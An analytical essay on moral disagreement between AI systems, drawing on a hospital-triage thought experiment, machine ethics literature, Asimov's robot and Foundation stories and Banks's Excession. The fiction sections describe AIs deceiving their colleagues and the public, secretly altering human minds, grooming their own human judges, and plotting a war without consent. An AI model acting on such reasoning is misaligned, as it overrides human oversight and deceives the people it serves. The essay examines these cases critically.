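# Moral disagreement between AI systems in fiction, machine ethics and experiments

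## What it means for machines to disagree about right and wrong

Moral disagreement between AI systems occurs when two or more systems give different verdicts on the same act and would still do so if they agreed on the facts. Such systems can work against each other even when each aims to do the right thing. The subject belongs mostly to machine ethics, the field of making machines behave ethically, and draws on moral philosophy, game theory and a good deal of science fiction. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and a moral verdict is an agent's output that an act is right, wrong, required or blameworthy.

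Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. Two computer systems recommend different patients. The figures below are invented.

| | Woman, aged 30 | Man, aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 90% | 70% |
| Further years of life after survival | 40 | 10 |
| Gain in survival from the bed | 30 points | 60 points |
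| Expected years of life gained | 12 | 6 |

This conflict can arise in at least four ways that look the same from the outside. In each case, one system outputs the woman's name and the other outputs the man's.

The systems may share a moral aim but disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts. If both aim to save as many lives as possible, the figures above lead both to choose the man. Then one system receives a blood test result that points to a second infection, and it lowers its estimate of his chance of surviving with the bed from 70% to 30%. His gain drops to 20 points, below the woman's 30, so that system chooses her instead.

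Or the systems may have different values. One counts lives saved and picks the man, while the other counts years of life saved and picks the woman, whose expected gain in years is twice his. They can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who should get the bed.

They may also interpret the same rule differently. Both systems follow the hospital's rule of giving the bed to the patient in greatest need. One defines need as the risk of dying without the bed, which is 90% for the man and 40% for the woman, so it chooses the man. The other defines it as the expected years of life lost without the bed, which is 16 for the woman (40% of 40) and 9 for the man (90% of 10), so it chooses the woman.

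Finally, the systems may have different owners. Two hospitals share the unit, and each has told its own system to secure the bed for its own patient. Both systems might well agree on which patient ought to have the bed, but they cannot both complete their tasks. This is an instruction conflict, which can arise even when the systems have the same values.

### What evidence can settle

Repeating the blood test resolves the conflict over the facts, provided both systems get the result. More evidence does not reliably resolve the other conflicts.

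Evidence sometimes helps to establish what the disputed rule means. The minutes of the committee that wrote it may show that "need" meant risk of death. But if the committee never considered an old patient competing with a young one, there is no intended meaning to find for that case. Somebody then has to decide what the rule will mean from now on, so the disagreement over how to read it becomes one about values.

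No measurement will show that lives count for more than years, but evidence can keep that disagreement from affecting the choice. If the man turns out to have no chance with or without the bed, both systems choose the woman, for different reasons, and nobody notices that they differ. Facts about the patients can't resolve the instruction conflict, so the owners have to change the tasks.

When two software systems disagree, researchers can find out what kind of conflict it is. They can give both systems the same patient data and see whether the verdicts still differ, then remove the owners' instructions and check again, a kind of test that people rarely submit to.

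One kind of disagreement doesn't fit this scheme well. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that agents with the same values, facing the same situation, can disagree because neither can think everything through. Their worked example is content moderation on a network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction the extremists alone, or the extremists and the connector. Polarisation spreads along the links, sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly, and welfare falls as polarisation and disagreement grow. A planner that looks two steps ahead chooses the wider sanction, which it scores at −0.088, against −0.297 for the narrower one. A planner that looks ten steps ahead accounts for more of the resentment and prefers the narrower sanction, at −0.581 against −0.715. The narrower sanction still scores higher when there is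 no limit on the horizon.

The planners use the same welfare formula and the same model of the network, but they allocate their computing differently. In the paper's model of computing use, an agent with a fixed amount of computing can't look as far ahead if it tracks more people and more links between them. In the simplest version, doubling what it tracks roughly halves how far ahead it can look. So one agent may track more people while another considers more distant consequences, and they may reach opposite verdicts.

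This is closer to a conflict over facts than one over values, since a longer calculation would end it. Most moral disagreement can't be explained this way, however. The example assumes that both planners are approximating one correct welfare formula, whereas the life-counting and year-counting systems in the hospital use different formulas. Kanwal and colleagues allow for that kind of disagreement too.

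### Verdicts without beliefs

*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes machine ethics, which tries to embed ethical theories in AI, from AI alignment, which develops techniques to make AI agents behave as people intend. The hospital systems could come from either field. A programmer might write a moral theory into one, and the other might learn from doctors' past decisions.

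Philosophers disagree about what it would take for either system to *believe* that its patient ought to have the bed. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler distinguishes machines that act from morality, because they respond to moral considerations, from machines that merely act in accordance with it. Much of machine ethics proceeds without settling the question. Vishwanath and Slavkovik point to "functional morality", a term from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen for machines with moderate autonomy that can detect morally significant situations and make acceptable choices in them. A machine can meet that description whether or not it has moral beliefs.

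Disagreement can be defined by outputs in the same way. If two systems name different patients for a hospital's one free bed, their verdicts conflict whatever lies behind them, and the hospital has to deal with that conflict tonight. But a verdict in this sense can be very shallow. If a system reverses its verdict when someone rewords the question, there is little reason to credit it with a value, and a "moral disagreement" with it may soon disappear.

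### One theory, many machines

An obvious remedy is to give every machine the same moral theory. Consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, looks like a good candidate because it seems to turn ethics into a calculation. Della Foresta (2020) argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that it should be the field's foundation.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, argue that making machines consequentialist would not stop them from disagreeing. Consequentialism has many of what they call "free variables", settings that the theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. Two consequentialist machines with different settings will sometimes choose different acts.

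Utilitarians disagree about how to measure welfare. According to a summary of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, those who count pleasure and pain disagree about how much each state is worth. Those who count satisfied preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether its satisfaction matters in itself or only the experience of satisfaction. If the woman had said before losing consciousness that she would rather the bed went to someone sicker, a system that counts years of life would still give it to her. A system that counts satisfied preferences might give it to the man. A system that counts only the experience of satisfaction would give her wish no weight unless she woke up and learned what happened. Existing proposals already differ on what to count. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* treats the fulfilment of preferences as the most plausible good, while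 Della Foresta cites an implementation of a utilitarianism based on pleasure.

Two systems can also disagree about how to combine the welfare of different people. A welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes by combining what each party gets. Suppose both systems measure welfare in expected years of life. If the woman gets the bed, she can expect 36 years and the man 1. If the man gets it, she can expect 24 and he 7. A system that ranks outcomes by the sum ranks the first higher, 37 to 31, while one that uses the smaller share ranks the second higher, 7 to 1. (Averaging agrees with summing here because the number of patients is fixed, but the two can differ when an act changes how many people there will be.) *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) makes the general point that any function that turns the welfare of several parties into a single number will fail to distinguish some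 dramatically different distributions. It concludes that consequentialism has "no universally acceptable evaluation function".

An instruction to maximise welfare does not specify whose welfare counts. The man may look after a wife who cannot live alone, and the instruction leaves open whether to include her, or next week's patients. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis on machine ethics, writes that the outcomes considered might be limited to members of one community or extend to all sentient beings on Earth, and might cover minutes or years.

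Nobody has settled these questions since 2009. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for consequentialist ethics that allows total welfare, average welfare, extra weight for the worse off and egalitarian measures, as well as broader or narrower moral communities. Two hospital AI systems could both comply with it fully and still choose different patients.

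Fixing all of these settings would still not fully determine what a machine does. Stenseke imagines a community whose members all agree on one moral theory and hire a team to build a machine that follows it. The builders have to interpret the theory and turn it into a way of deciding, such as judging each act separately or following rules that usually lead to good outcomes. They then have to write the algorithm and make it work in a particular place. Each step involves choices that affect what the machine does, and two teams could choose differently.

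### Why human agreement is weak evidence

One objection is that machines with different moral theories might still agree about what to do. Human consequentialists disagree about whether to maximize pleasure or satisfy preferences, and whether to count total or average welfare, yet they mostly recommend the same acts.

According to LessWrong's summary, Shulman and colleagues reply that people's moral theories do not produce their agreement. Research in moral psychology suggests that people reach moral decisions largely through unconscious intuitions and justify them afterwards. Two utilitarians with different formulas agree that nobody should kill a healthy visitor for organs because both find the idea appalling, and each then finds a reason why their formula does not require it. A machine that runs on the formula alone has no such reaction unless its designers built one in. Agreement among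 people is therefore weak evidence of what machines with the same explicit principles would do.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a machine that is powerful enough to reshape the world and does exactly what its goal specifies. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one blissful experience. If its goal were to minimise human suffering, it would seem to do best by painlessly killing everyone. If its goal were to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Although philosophers who hold these three views can serve on the same ethics committee, machines that carried them out at full power would be in conflict over what to do with the planet.

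Stenseke argues that moral theories agree far more often than they disagree, and that philosophers lose sight of this because they design dilemmas to make the theories disagree. He cites Derek Parfit, who held that philosophers in the main ethical traditions are climbing the same mountain from different sides.

On most nights in a hospital, only one patient needs a free bed, or one would obviously benefit more, so any reasonable formula for assigning it would select the same patient. The formulas give different results when something is scarce, or when a machine has options that no human committee ever had. Agreement on ordinary cases is therefore poor evidence of agreement on the cases where it matters most.

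The argument applies most cleanly to machines whose designers write the theory in. A machine that learns from human examples may pick up many of the intuitions that no formula contains, and may then agree with other such machines for much the same reasons that people agree with each other. Shulman and colleagues were also wary of learning from examples, since a machine can generalise wrongly from them. They wanted machine ethics to draw on moral psychology instead of waiting for philosophers to reach a consensus. In a companion paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton found little agreement on what moral structure machines should have. They listed proposals ranging from the Golden Rule and Kant's ethics to artificial evolution for the "survival of the most moral".

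### Seven cases

Seven conflicts between machines show what such differences can lead to. Three come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots disagree about the good of humanity. The Minds of Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession*, machines far more intelligent than people, disagree about whether to provoke a war. The third case combines two stories in which rival systems make contact, Colossus with Guardian and the Machine with Samaritan. The other four come from theory and experiment: programs from machine ethics that judge, argue and vote; two impartial agents that fail to cooperate; language models that debate moral dilemmas; and Claude agents given incompatible instructions.

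These cases are worth comparing because their conflicts have different sources. Some of the machines interpret a shared rule differently, some have different welfare functions, and some differ only in their orders. The fiction is useful as a set of models. A novelist can stipulate what each machine values, knows and can do, which is impossible in a laboratory, and a reader can then state those assumptions and check whether the conflict follows from them. The experiments, unlike the fiction, provide some evidence about how real systems behave, but with much less at stake.

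The same questions apply to every case: what the machines share, what divides them, what they can do to each other, and how the dispute ends. In the hospital case, the systems share a patient list but differ over a formula, neither can interfere with the other, and the doctor on duty decides. The doctor is an arbiter, meaning a person, institution or system whose decision all parties to a dispute accept. If there were no doctor and each system could lock the ward or switch off the other, the same gap between 37 and 31 would be much more dangerous.

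## Asimov's robots divide over the good of humanity

In Isaac Asimov's fiction, nearly every robot starts from the same short rulebook. Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940, having tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers. His own robots are engineering products, and their designers build the rules so deeply into their "positronic" brains that a robot can't simply choose to break them. He worked the rules out with the editor John W. Campbell, and all of them first appeared together in the story "Runaround" (1942). In plain words, the Three Laws of Robotics are:

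1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Each law applies only once the laws above it are satisfied. In *Re-Discovering Adam Smith*, the novelist David Brin (2018) compares this arrangement to a nest of Russian dolls. A robot will refuse an order to hit a bystander, but it will obey an order to walk into a furnace as long as no human gets hurt as a result.

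In 1985 Asimov added a law that outranked the others and numbered it zero, so that lower-numbered laws would still take priority. Under the Zeroth Law, a robot must not injure humanity or allow it to come to harm through inaction. A robot may therefore injure a person, despite the First Law, if sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), an article for computing professionals that treats the stories as a thought experiment in engineering, compares the two versions. The revision moved the highest priority from the individual human being to the species.

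Asimov's robots don't always apply the ranking of their laws strictly. In "Runaround", a robot has a weakly worded order to approach a dangerous spot and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The order should take priority, but the robot circles the spot at the distance where the two pressures balance. The laws behave like forces of varying strength, and two strong ones in opposition can freeze a robot's brain altogether, a condition called "roblock" in Asimov's later novels.

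### Four Machines, no dispute

Asimov used the idea behind the Zeroth Law long before he named it. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), a giant computer called a Machine runs the economy in each of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small faults. World Steel is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has dropped at the mercury mines of Almadén. Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the Society.

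Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that he has it backwards. A Machine learns from disobedience, so if an executive tends to depart from its instructions, it adjusts the next set so that his departure leads to the right result. She concludes that the faults must be deliberate. Calvin argues that because the Machines work for all of humanity and not for any one person, the First Law becomes, for them, a ban on harming humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the loss of the Machines, so they protect themselves by easing their opponents out of important jobs.

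The Machines do as little damage as they can. One man loses his factory and finds other work, and an engineer quits after the Machine contradicts his calculations. When Byerley asked a Machine about the problem, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin takes this to mean that people would be unhappier if they knew the explanation. She admits that her account is a guess, though one based on a lifetime's work with robots.

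The four Machines never disagree, and Asimov doesn't explain why. Calvin says that humanity might be best off in a farming society, in one great city, under a caste system or in anarchy, and that only the Machines know which. But the regions want different things. The Tropics are expanding fast, while Europe's leader is content for her region to be an "economic appendage" of the North. A Machine in Nigeria and a Machine in Geneva could have the same data and still rank humanity's possible futures differently. Asimov treats the good of humanity as a fact that a large enough computer can find, and on that assumption four computers would agree about it as they would about a sum.

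### Giskard acts, and breaks down

*Robots and Empire* (1985) drops that assumption. Its main characters are the robots Daneel Olivaw, who can pass for human, and Giskard Reventlov, who is visibly a robot but can secretly read and adjust minds. Kelden Amadiro, a roboticist from the planet Aurora, plans to destroy the population of Earth with a device that speeds up radioactive decay in Earth's crust. The robots discover the plan, but the First Law stops them from attacking him.

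Clarke traces the steps by which Daneel reasons towards a higher law. The robots realise that roboticists can change what the laws do without rewriting them, by changing the definition of a human being. One robot argues that if people can modify the laws in that way, perhaps robots can too, but his brain begins to lock before he can finish his sentence. No robot states that humanity as a whole matters more than one human being until later, when there is a clear threat to the species.

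Asimov Wiki's *Robots and Empire* describes an earlier episode on the planet Solaria, in which a robot overseer attacks a visiting party and overpowers Daneel before suddenly shutting down. The overseer's makers had given it a narrow definition of "human", which covered a woman born on Solaria but not the visitor from another world beside her. The overseer and Daneel have the same First Law, word for word. They fight because they define "human" differently, much as the two hospital systems chose different patients because of the word "need".

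At the climax, Giskard alters Amadiro's brain to stop him. Amadiro's assistant, Levular Mandamus, then claims that he only ever wanted to poison Earth slowly, over decades, which would give people time to leave. Giskard thinks that humanity has grown stagnant and that losing Earth would push it out into the galaxy. He lets Mandamus start the process, then wipes Mandamus's memory of doing so. Giskard passes his mental powers to Daneel before his brain fails soon afterwards.

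Asimov treats the laws as opposing forces, which explains Giskard's breakdown. The First Law pushed him not to injure anyone, and he could see the injury he was doing. The Zeroth Law pushed the other way, but its strength depended on his confidence in a forecast about the next several centuries, and he wasn't confident enough. The forecast turned out well by his own standard, since the emigrants' descendants founded a Galactic Empire.

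Daneel survives and steers human history for the next twenty thousand years. According to *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025), Asimov's late novels join his robot, empire and Foundation stories into one future history, which leads towards a single consciousness spanning the galaxy. His characters accept this consciousness as the natural and desirable end of human history. Asimov never wrote a war between robots over whether Daneel had the right to do this.

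### Later authors supply the opposition

After Asimov's death in 1992, his estate authorised three other novelists, Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin, to continue the Foundation series. In a panel discussion published as *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997), Brin called the robots who follow Giskard and Daneel "heretics". He said their new Zeroth Law lets them do anything they can rationalise as good for humanity in the long run. He planned a counter-reformation against these "Giskardian" robots by "Calvinian" robots, who revere Susan Calvin, deny that the Zeroth Law exists, and believe that people should be obeyed and told the truth about their past.

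Calvin is an odd namesake for them, because in Asimov's 1950 story she is the first to extend the First Law to humanity as a whole. When Byerley calls the result horrible, she answers that perhaps it is wonderful.

The Calvinians oppose Daneel in Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998). The novel is set around the trial of Hari Seldon, a mathematician whose science of "psychohistory" predicts how whole societies will behave. Seldon plans to shorten the dark age that will follow the fall of the Galactic Empire, and Daneel has been guiding him from behind the scenes. A group of Calvinians tries to wreck the project and fails. Lodovik Trema, whom Asimov Reviews describes as one of Daneel's trusted lieutenants, has the laws wiped from his brain in an accident and begins to question Daneel's methods too.

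By the time of Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), the Zeroth Law robots and the Calvinians have both split into factions. In a review of the novel, Olson calls the details of these schisms brilliant and writes that "it would have happened just like that."

The third season of the television series *Foundation* (2025) gives the dispute a different history. Its last surviving robot is Demerzel, whose name Daneel uses as an alias in Asimov's books. According to SlashFilm's *Foundation Season 3 Finally Explains How The Robot Wars Started*, Demerzel explains in the first episode that as robots grew in number, they began to argue about what counted as harming a human. One of them then proposed the Zeroth Law. But people were driving themselves towards extinction, so robots that did nothing would let humanity come to harm, and robots that intervened might have to harm people. The robots' disagreement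 over what to do started the Robot Wars, in which they fought each other, and humans destroyed all of them except Demerzel, who had been a general.

### One broken arm

An invented case shows what the two sides disagree about. Two robots are watching a technician who is about to start an experiment, and they agree on every fact. The experiment has a two-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A delay would allow a safer design and cut the chance to one in a million, but the only way to cause a delay is to break the technician's arm.

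The Calvinian robot's rules forbid breaking the technician's arm, because the technician is a human being and the injury is certain. The Giskardian robot's rules require it, because the Zeroth Law comes first and humanity would be safer. More accurate measurements of the risk would not resolve the disagreement, since both verdicts stay the same if the risk turns out to be twice or half as large. If there turns out to be no risk, both robots leave the technician alone, but they still disagree about what they should have done if there had been one.

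The First Law seems to cover this case already, because if humanity dies, every human being dies, and a robot that stood by would have let them come to harm. Byerley's world has 3.3 billion people, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 3,300 lives on average. Some of Asimov's robots do reason this way. In one story that Clarke quotes, the justification is that judging people's individual worth would delay a robot's decision too long, so "we go by numbers". Clarke finds that the stories are inconsistent about how a robot should weigh a likely small harm to one person against an unlikely large one. A Calvinian robot that counted expected deaths would break the arm too, so the dispute arises only if the Calvinian ignores very small risks.

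Changing the case removes that loophole. Suppose the experiment can't kill anyone, but might lead people to happily have fewer children until, after several centuries, nobody is left. This decline would end humanity without harming any human being. Even a careful count gives the Calvinian only one injured person, the technician, while the Giskardian still sees a risk to the species. The robots now disagree about whether humanity has a good of its own, separate from the good of the people in it, and counting injuries can't settle that.

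The robots also can't agree to differ, because Asimov's top two laws cover inaction as well as action. The First Law forbids the Calvinian to stand by while the technician gets hurt, so it has to stop the Giskardian. The Giskardian has to get past it, because the Zeroth Law forbids standing by while humanity is in danger. Two hospital systems that disagree can each file a recommendation and leave the rest to a doctor, but Asimov's laws require robots to interfere whenever they disagree about an injury.

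### Harm to humanity has no unit

In *Robots and Empire*, a human roboticist attacks the Zeroth Law as soon as she hears it. She says a robot can see an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction, and asks, "Can you point to it?" The later reply is that a telepathic robot can sense the combined mental hum of Earth's population, and might imagine the same for the galaxy. Even if that is true, the hum only locates humanity, and a change in its volume wouldn't tell a robot whether losing Earth was good for the species.

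Clarke points out that "humanity" can mean all living people or something over and above them, as "the State" is more than its citizens. Asimov uses both meanings at once when a character compares humanity to a tapestry and each life to a thread. Giskard's decision about Earth drives billions of people from their homes, so it looks terrible under the first meaning but defensible under the second.

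One of the robots objects that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks Asimov exaggerates the contrast, since harm to one person also involves probabilities, but he accepts that the estimates become much harder for large groups. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set about twenty thousand years later, Daneel tells a human visitor that the Zeroth Law was the answer in theory, but "in practice, we could never decide".

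Ranking the Zeroth Law strictly above the First makes the problem worse. Almost anything a robot does could slightly change the long-term risk to humanity, so the robot's guesses about that risk would decide every case and the First Law would never affect the outcome. A robot can avoid this by ignoring effects on humanity below some threshold, but the law doesn't specify one, so it isn't surprising that Brin's factions keep splitting. Two loyal Giskardian robots might choose thresholds of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and they would then disagree about the technician's arm almost as sharply as either disagrees with a Calvinian.

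They could also disagree about what to aim for. In a review for the science fiction society NESFA of one of the sequels, Elisabeth Carey writes that Daneel always takes the safest path for the species, not the best one, and that his laws prevent him from properly telling the two apart. A robot that must not let humanity come to harm has a strong reason to prevent disasters, but a much weaker reason to let people take risks that might improve their lives. Fifteen thousand years of stagnation under a stable empire can therefore look like success.

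### To each side, the other looks broken

People who disagree about ethics can usually see each other as sane. This is harder for Asimov's robots, because their makers tell everyone that a robot physically cannot break the laws. In his first robot story, a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail. So when a robot sees another robot break the law as the first understands it, the obvious conclusion is that the other is faulty.

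Each side has evidence for this diagnosis. Calvinians see Giskardians injure people, which the Three Laws forbid, and Giskardians see Calvinians stand by while humanity is in danger, which the Zeroth Law forbids. Asimov Wiki, a fan encyclopedia that combines Asimov's stories with those of later authors, records that some robots considered the Zeroth Law blasphemous. On the 1996 panel, Brin called the Giskardians heretics. But one part of the novel he wrote afterward follows Dors Venabili, a robot on Daneel's side who was once Seldon's wife, and she sees the Calvinians as "heretical".

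Whether the winning side sees its opponents as faulty determines what it does with them. In Brin's *Foundation's Triumph*, Daneel's forces capture thirty Calvinians and send them to a secret repair world, where technicians will convert them to the Zeroth Law. Nobody proposes to argue with them. Repair makes sense if the prisoners are faulty machines, but an inspection can only show whether a robot meets the standard the inspector already accepts, so Calvinian technicians could find the same fault in Daneel and remove the Zeroth Law.

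Trema hijacks the prisoners on the way. He no longer has any built-in laws and acts ethically by choice, as a person might. Daneel can't decide how to treat him, but Dors thinks that Daneel's side should have destroyed Trema as soon as it discovered his condition, since his private ethics might lead him to harm someone at any moment. She concludes that the First and Zeroth Laws both compel her to act, but she doesn't consider what Trema has done. Learning agents can make a related mistake when a partner reaches a different verdict and they take this for defection, in which the partner breaks their cooperation for its own gain.

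### The laws protect people, not robots

Dors can plan to destroy Trema because none of the laws protects him from her. The First Law protects human beings, the Zeroth Law protects humanity, and the Third Law makes a robot protect itself but not other robots. Olson points out in his review that the robots therefore have no qualms about destroying one another, and Brin's novel mentions secret wars between them.

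The gap already appears in Asimov's own books. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), the robot Giskard has shut down the brain of Jander Panell, a humanlike robot. According to Asimov Wiki, he wanted to stop Amadiro from learning how to build such robots by studying Panell. Giskard did this well before he had a Zeroth Law to justify it, but he didn't need one because Panell wasn't human.

Clarke, taking an engineer's point of view, writes that the laws govern dealings between robots and people but fail to address large numbers of robots working together. He proposes extra laws under which a robot would obey its superior robots and protect them from destruction. These would keep order within one hierarchy but wouldn't help when two are at war, since Daneel and the Calvinians have no authority over each other.

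The original laws give a robot some indirect protection. The First Law counts against destroying it if that would hurt a person, and its owner can order other robots to leave it alone. The robots in Brin's novel lack even this protection, because they live in hiding and no human owner would miss them. Olson explains that the wars had to be secret because all the robots agreed that people would be harmed by learning that there were robots among them. The First Law therefore keeps people from finding out about the fighting. Brin had originally planned for the Calvinians to believe that people should know the truth.

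### In search of a human judge

The robots have reason to keep their conflict secret. Both sides still accept the Second Law, so in principle any human who learned of the fighting could order them to stop. But Clarke observes that the laws give no person more authority than another, so a second human could cancel the order. A Giskardian could also refuse any order that it thought would harm humanity.

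According to Asimov Reviews, several robot factions in Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* pursue the aged Hari Seldon because he has enough prestige to settle their differences or bring down their enemies. One group of Calvinians kidnaps him, takes him to Earth and offers to send him five hundred years into the future, when Daneel will reveal his real plan for humanity, so that Seldon can judge it. Daneel and Seldon's granddaughter stop them before he can make the journey. Seldon and Daneel part as friends, still disagreeing about whether humanity will become one shared mind. According to Asimov Wiki, the wars resume centuries later, with no recorded result.

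Dors comes closest to changing sides. Trema gives her Giskard's preserved head, and from its memories she learns how the Zeroth Law began. In a passage quoted in Switzer's review of *Foundation's Triumph*, Dors still thinks that Daneel was right and that the early Calvinians were "simply wrong", but she is upset that he and Giskard adopted the law without consulting a single human being.

Consulting people might not have been enough, because the robots could shape the people they consulted. On the 1996 panel, Brin suggested that the Giskardians still feel the pull of the older laws and prefer to have a human order them to do what they have already decided. So they raise suitable humans, such as Seldon, whose mind they shape so that he becomes obsessed with predicting society. They then ask him to design a society that fits his equations. They bring up another man, Golan Trevize, to believe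 that he is always right, and then let him choose humanity's future. Seldon would therefore have been a compromised judge, since the plan that made him famous, as Carey puts it, "is really Daneel's plan".

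## The Minds of Excession divide over provoking a war

Between 1987 and 2012 the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published ten books about the Culture, a spacefaring society of humanoid species and intelligent machines. The Culture can make almost anything anyone wants, and it has no money, no written laws and hardly any government. Its most powerful machines, the Minds, do most of the planning and run the giant ships and artificial worlds where people live. The machines have no built-in laws to disagree about. Each Mind has its own personality, and the ships' names are mostly jokes. *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) uses the novels to explore how such machines could change a community's political life.

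The Culture is peaceful at home but interferes abroad. A service called Contact handles relations with other societies, and its secret branch, Special Circumstances, does the unsavoury work, which can include organising coups and civil wars. *A Political History of the Future* (Wrong Questions, 2018) says it is hard to tell whether readers should approve of the Culture or be horrified by it. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds themselves disagree about how far such interference may go.

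### A war the Affront would seem to start

A black sphere appears at the edge of Culture space. It seems to be older than the universe, and it resists every attempt to examine it. The Minds call it the Excession. A few senior Minds, known as the Interesting Times Gang, take charge of the response.

Some of the Minds are also thinking about the Affront, an expanding alien species that torments its subject peoples, its females and its junior males. TV Tropes, a fan encyclopedia of storytelling devices, records that when the Affront learned to alter genes, they changed their females to feel only pain and fear during sex. Other species meant the name "Affront" as a criticism, but the species took it as a compliment.

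According to SelfAwarePatterns's review of the novel, the Culture's policy has been to contain the Affront and try to improve them. The Affront want friendly relations, so the rest of the galaxy would see the Culture as the aggressor if it attacked. Some Minds in the Gang therefore arrange for the Affront to attack first. With the help of a Culture warship, the *Attitude Adjuster*, they manipulate a group of Affronters into stealing a fleet of stored Culture warships, and they deceive the Minds of those ships. The Affront use the fleet to try to claim the Excession, and the theft gives the Culture an excuse for war.

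Kirkus Reviews writes that the Affront "seize the opportunity" to hijack the fleet while the Culture is distracted, which is what the plotters wanted everyone to believe. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, blames the whole Gang for the plot, but only some of its members took part, and they deceived the others along with the rest of the Culture.

### Centuries of cruelty against one war

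The plotters' case starts with the suffering the Affront will keep causing. Many outsiders find the Affront funny and likeable, and hope they will mellow. The *Attitude Adjuster* thinks the good cheer is partly an act and that "their cruelty was the point". If so, containing the Affront and waiting for them to mellow would leave each new generation of victims to suffer for nothing.

Minds also tend to justify their dirty tricks by counting the lives saved over several centuries. As an invented example, suppose the Affront ruin 10 million lives a year, and a war that would reform them for good would kill a billion people. Over 300 years the war would spare 3 billion people, three times as many as it killed. But if it had only a one in four chance of reforming the Affront, it would spare 750 million on average, fewer than it killed.

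Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000), set about three centuries after *Excession*, gives reason to doubt such forecasts. The Culture secretly backs an egalitarian movement among the Chelgrians, who live under a strict caste system, and this leads to a civil war that kills billions of them. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs asks why the Minds failed to foresee this. He concludes that, unless Banks was being careless, even a machine that can run a world of thirty billion people can't predict how people will respond to conflict.

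Even if the forecast were reliable, there would be other objections. The plotters have to lie to the Affront, the stolen warships and their own colleagues. The war would kill people who would otherwise have lived, probably including some of the Affront's victims. Nobody has asked those victims whether they want to be rescued this way, or the Culture's citizens whether they want to fight. A plotter could reply that the victims never consented to their present situation either, and that the Affront would be unlikely to allow a vote.

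Scholars have recognised this as a familiar political problem. After Banks died in 2013, the international relations scholar Patrick Thaddeus Jackson wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the novels are about "the dilemma of liberal empire", in which a free and tolerant society is tempted to use illiberal means to make its neighbours more like itself. Jacobs compares the Culture's foreign policy to George W. Bush's attempt to spread American democracy by force, though Banks himself despised Bush.

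### What the two sides share

Nobody in the Culture defends what the Affront do. The plotters and their opponents come from the same society, and a passage in Banks's first Culture novel says it holds a few absolutes, that life and pleasure are good and death and pain are bad. Both sides know much the same things about the Affront. The opponents don't know about the plot at first, but they become more hostile to it when they find out, so the disagreement isn't due to missing information.

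The two sides do disagree about which means are allowed. If a plotter and an opponent both accept the forecast of 3 billion people spared and a billion killed, the plotter can count the lies as a small additional harm, while the opponent may hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

The Minds also disagree about who may decide to go to war. Centuries before *Excession*, the Culture fought the Idirans, a fanatically religious people, in a war its Minds expected to kill billions. The Culture chose that war openly, and citizens who rejected it could leave, as a group called the Peace Faction did. A Mind that supported the Idiran War but opposes the plot can't object to every war fought for a good cause, so its objection is that a few Minds are choosing one for everybody. A member of the Peace Faction would object to war as a means, and would reject the new one even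 if the whole Culture had voted for it.

Special Circumstances makes the question of authority harder. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), one of its agents says the organisation works where the normal rules of right and wrong break down, as physical laws do in a black hole. Her listener says this might sound like a good excuse for bad behaviour, and she concedes that it may be only that.

Boucher and McAvan, in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, compare the branch to the jurist Carl Schmitt's state of exception, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to meet a threat to society's existence. The comparison fits the plotters' reasoning better than their situation. The Affront were cruel but too weak to threaten the Culture's survival, so the plotters had to create the emergency themselves.

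Boucher and McAvan also describe the Minds as split into two camps, one curious about the Excession and the other trying to trap the Affront. Most of the Culture's Minds are in neither camp because they don't know there is a choice to make.

### One Mind is enough to start a war

Acting alone for a group is risky even when everyone in the group means well. Suppose ten Minds each consider whether to provoke a war that would in fact do more harm than good. Each judges carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the war is worth it. If any one of them can start the war and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If starting it takes six votes, the chance of war falls to about one in 7,000.

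Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The war happens if the most optimistic Mind wants it, however many others would have objected. Secrecy makes this worse because plotters recruit Minds likely to agree and avoid those that might have found a mistake in the plan. A vote would help less if the Minds tended to make the same mistakes, as machines built in the same way might.

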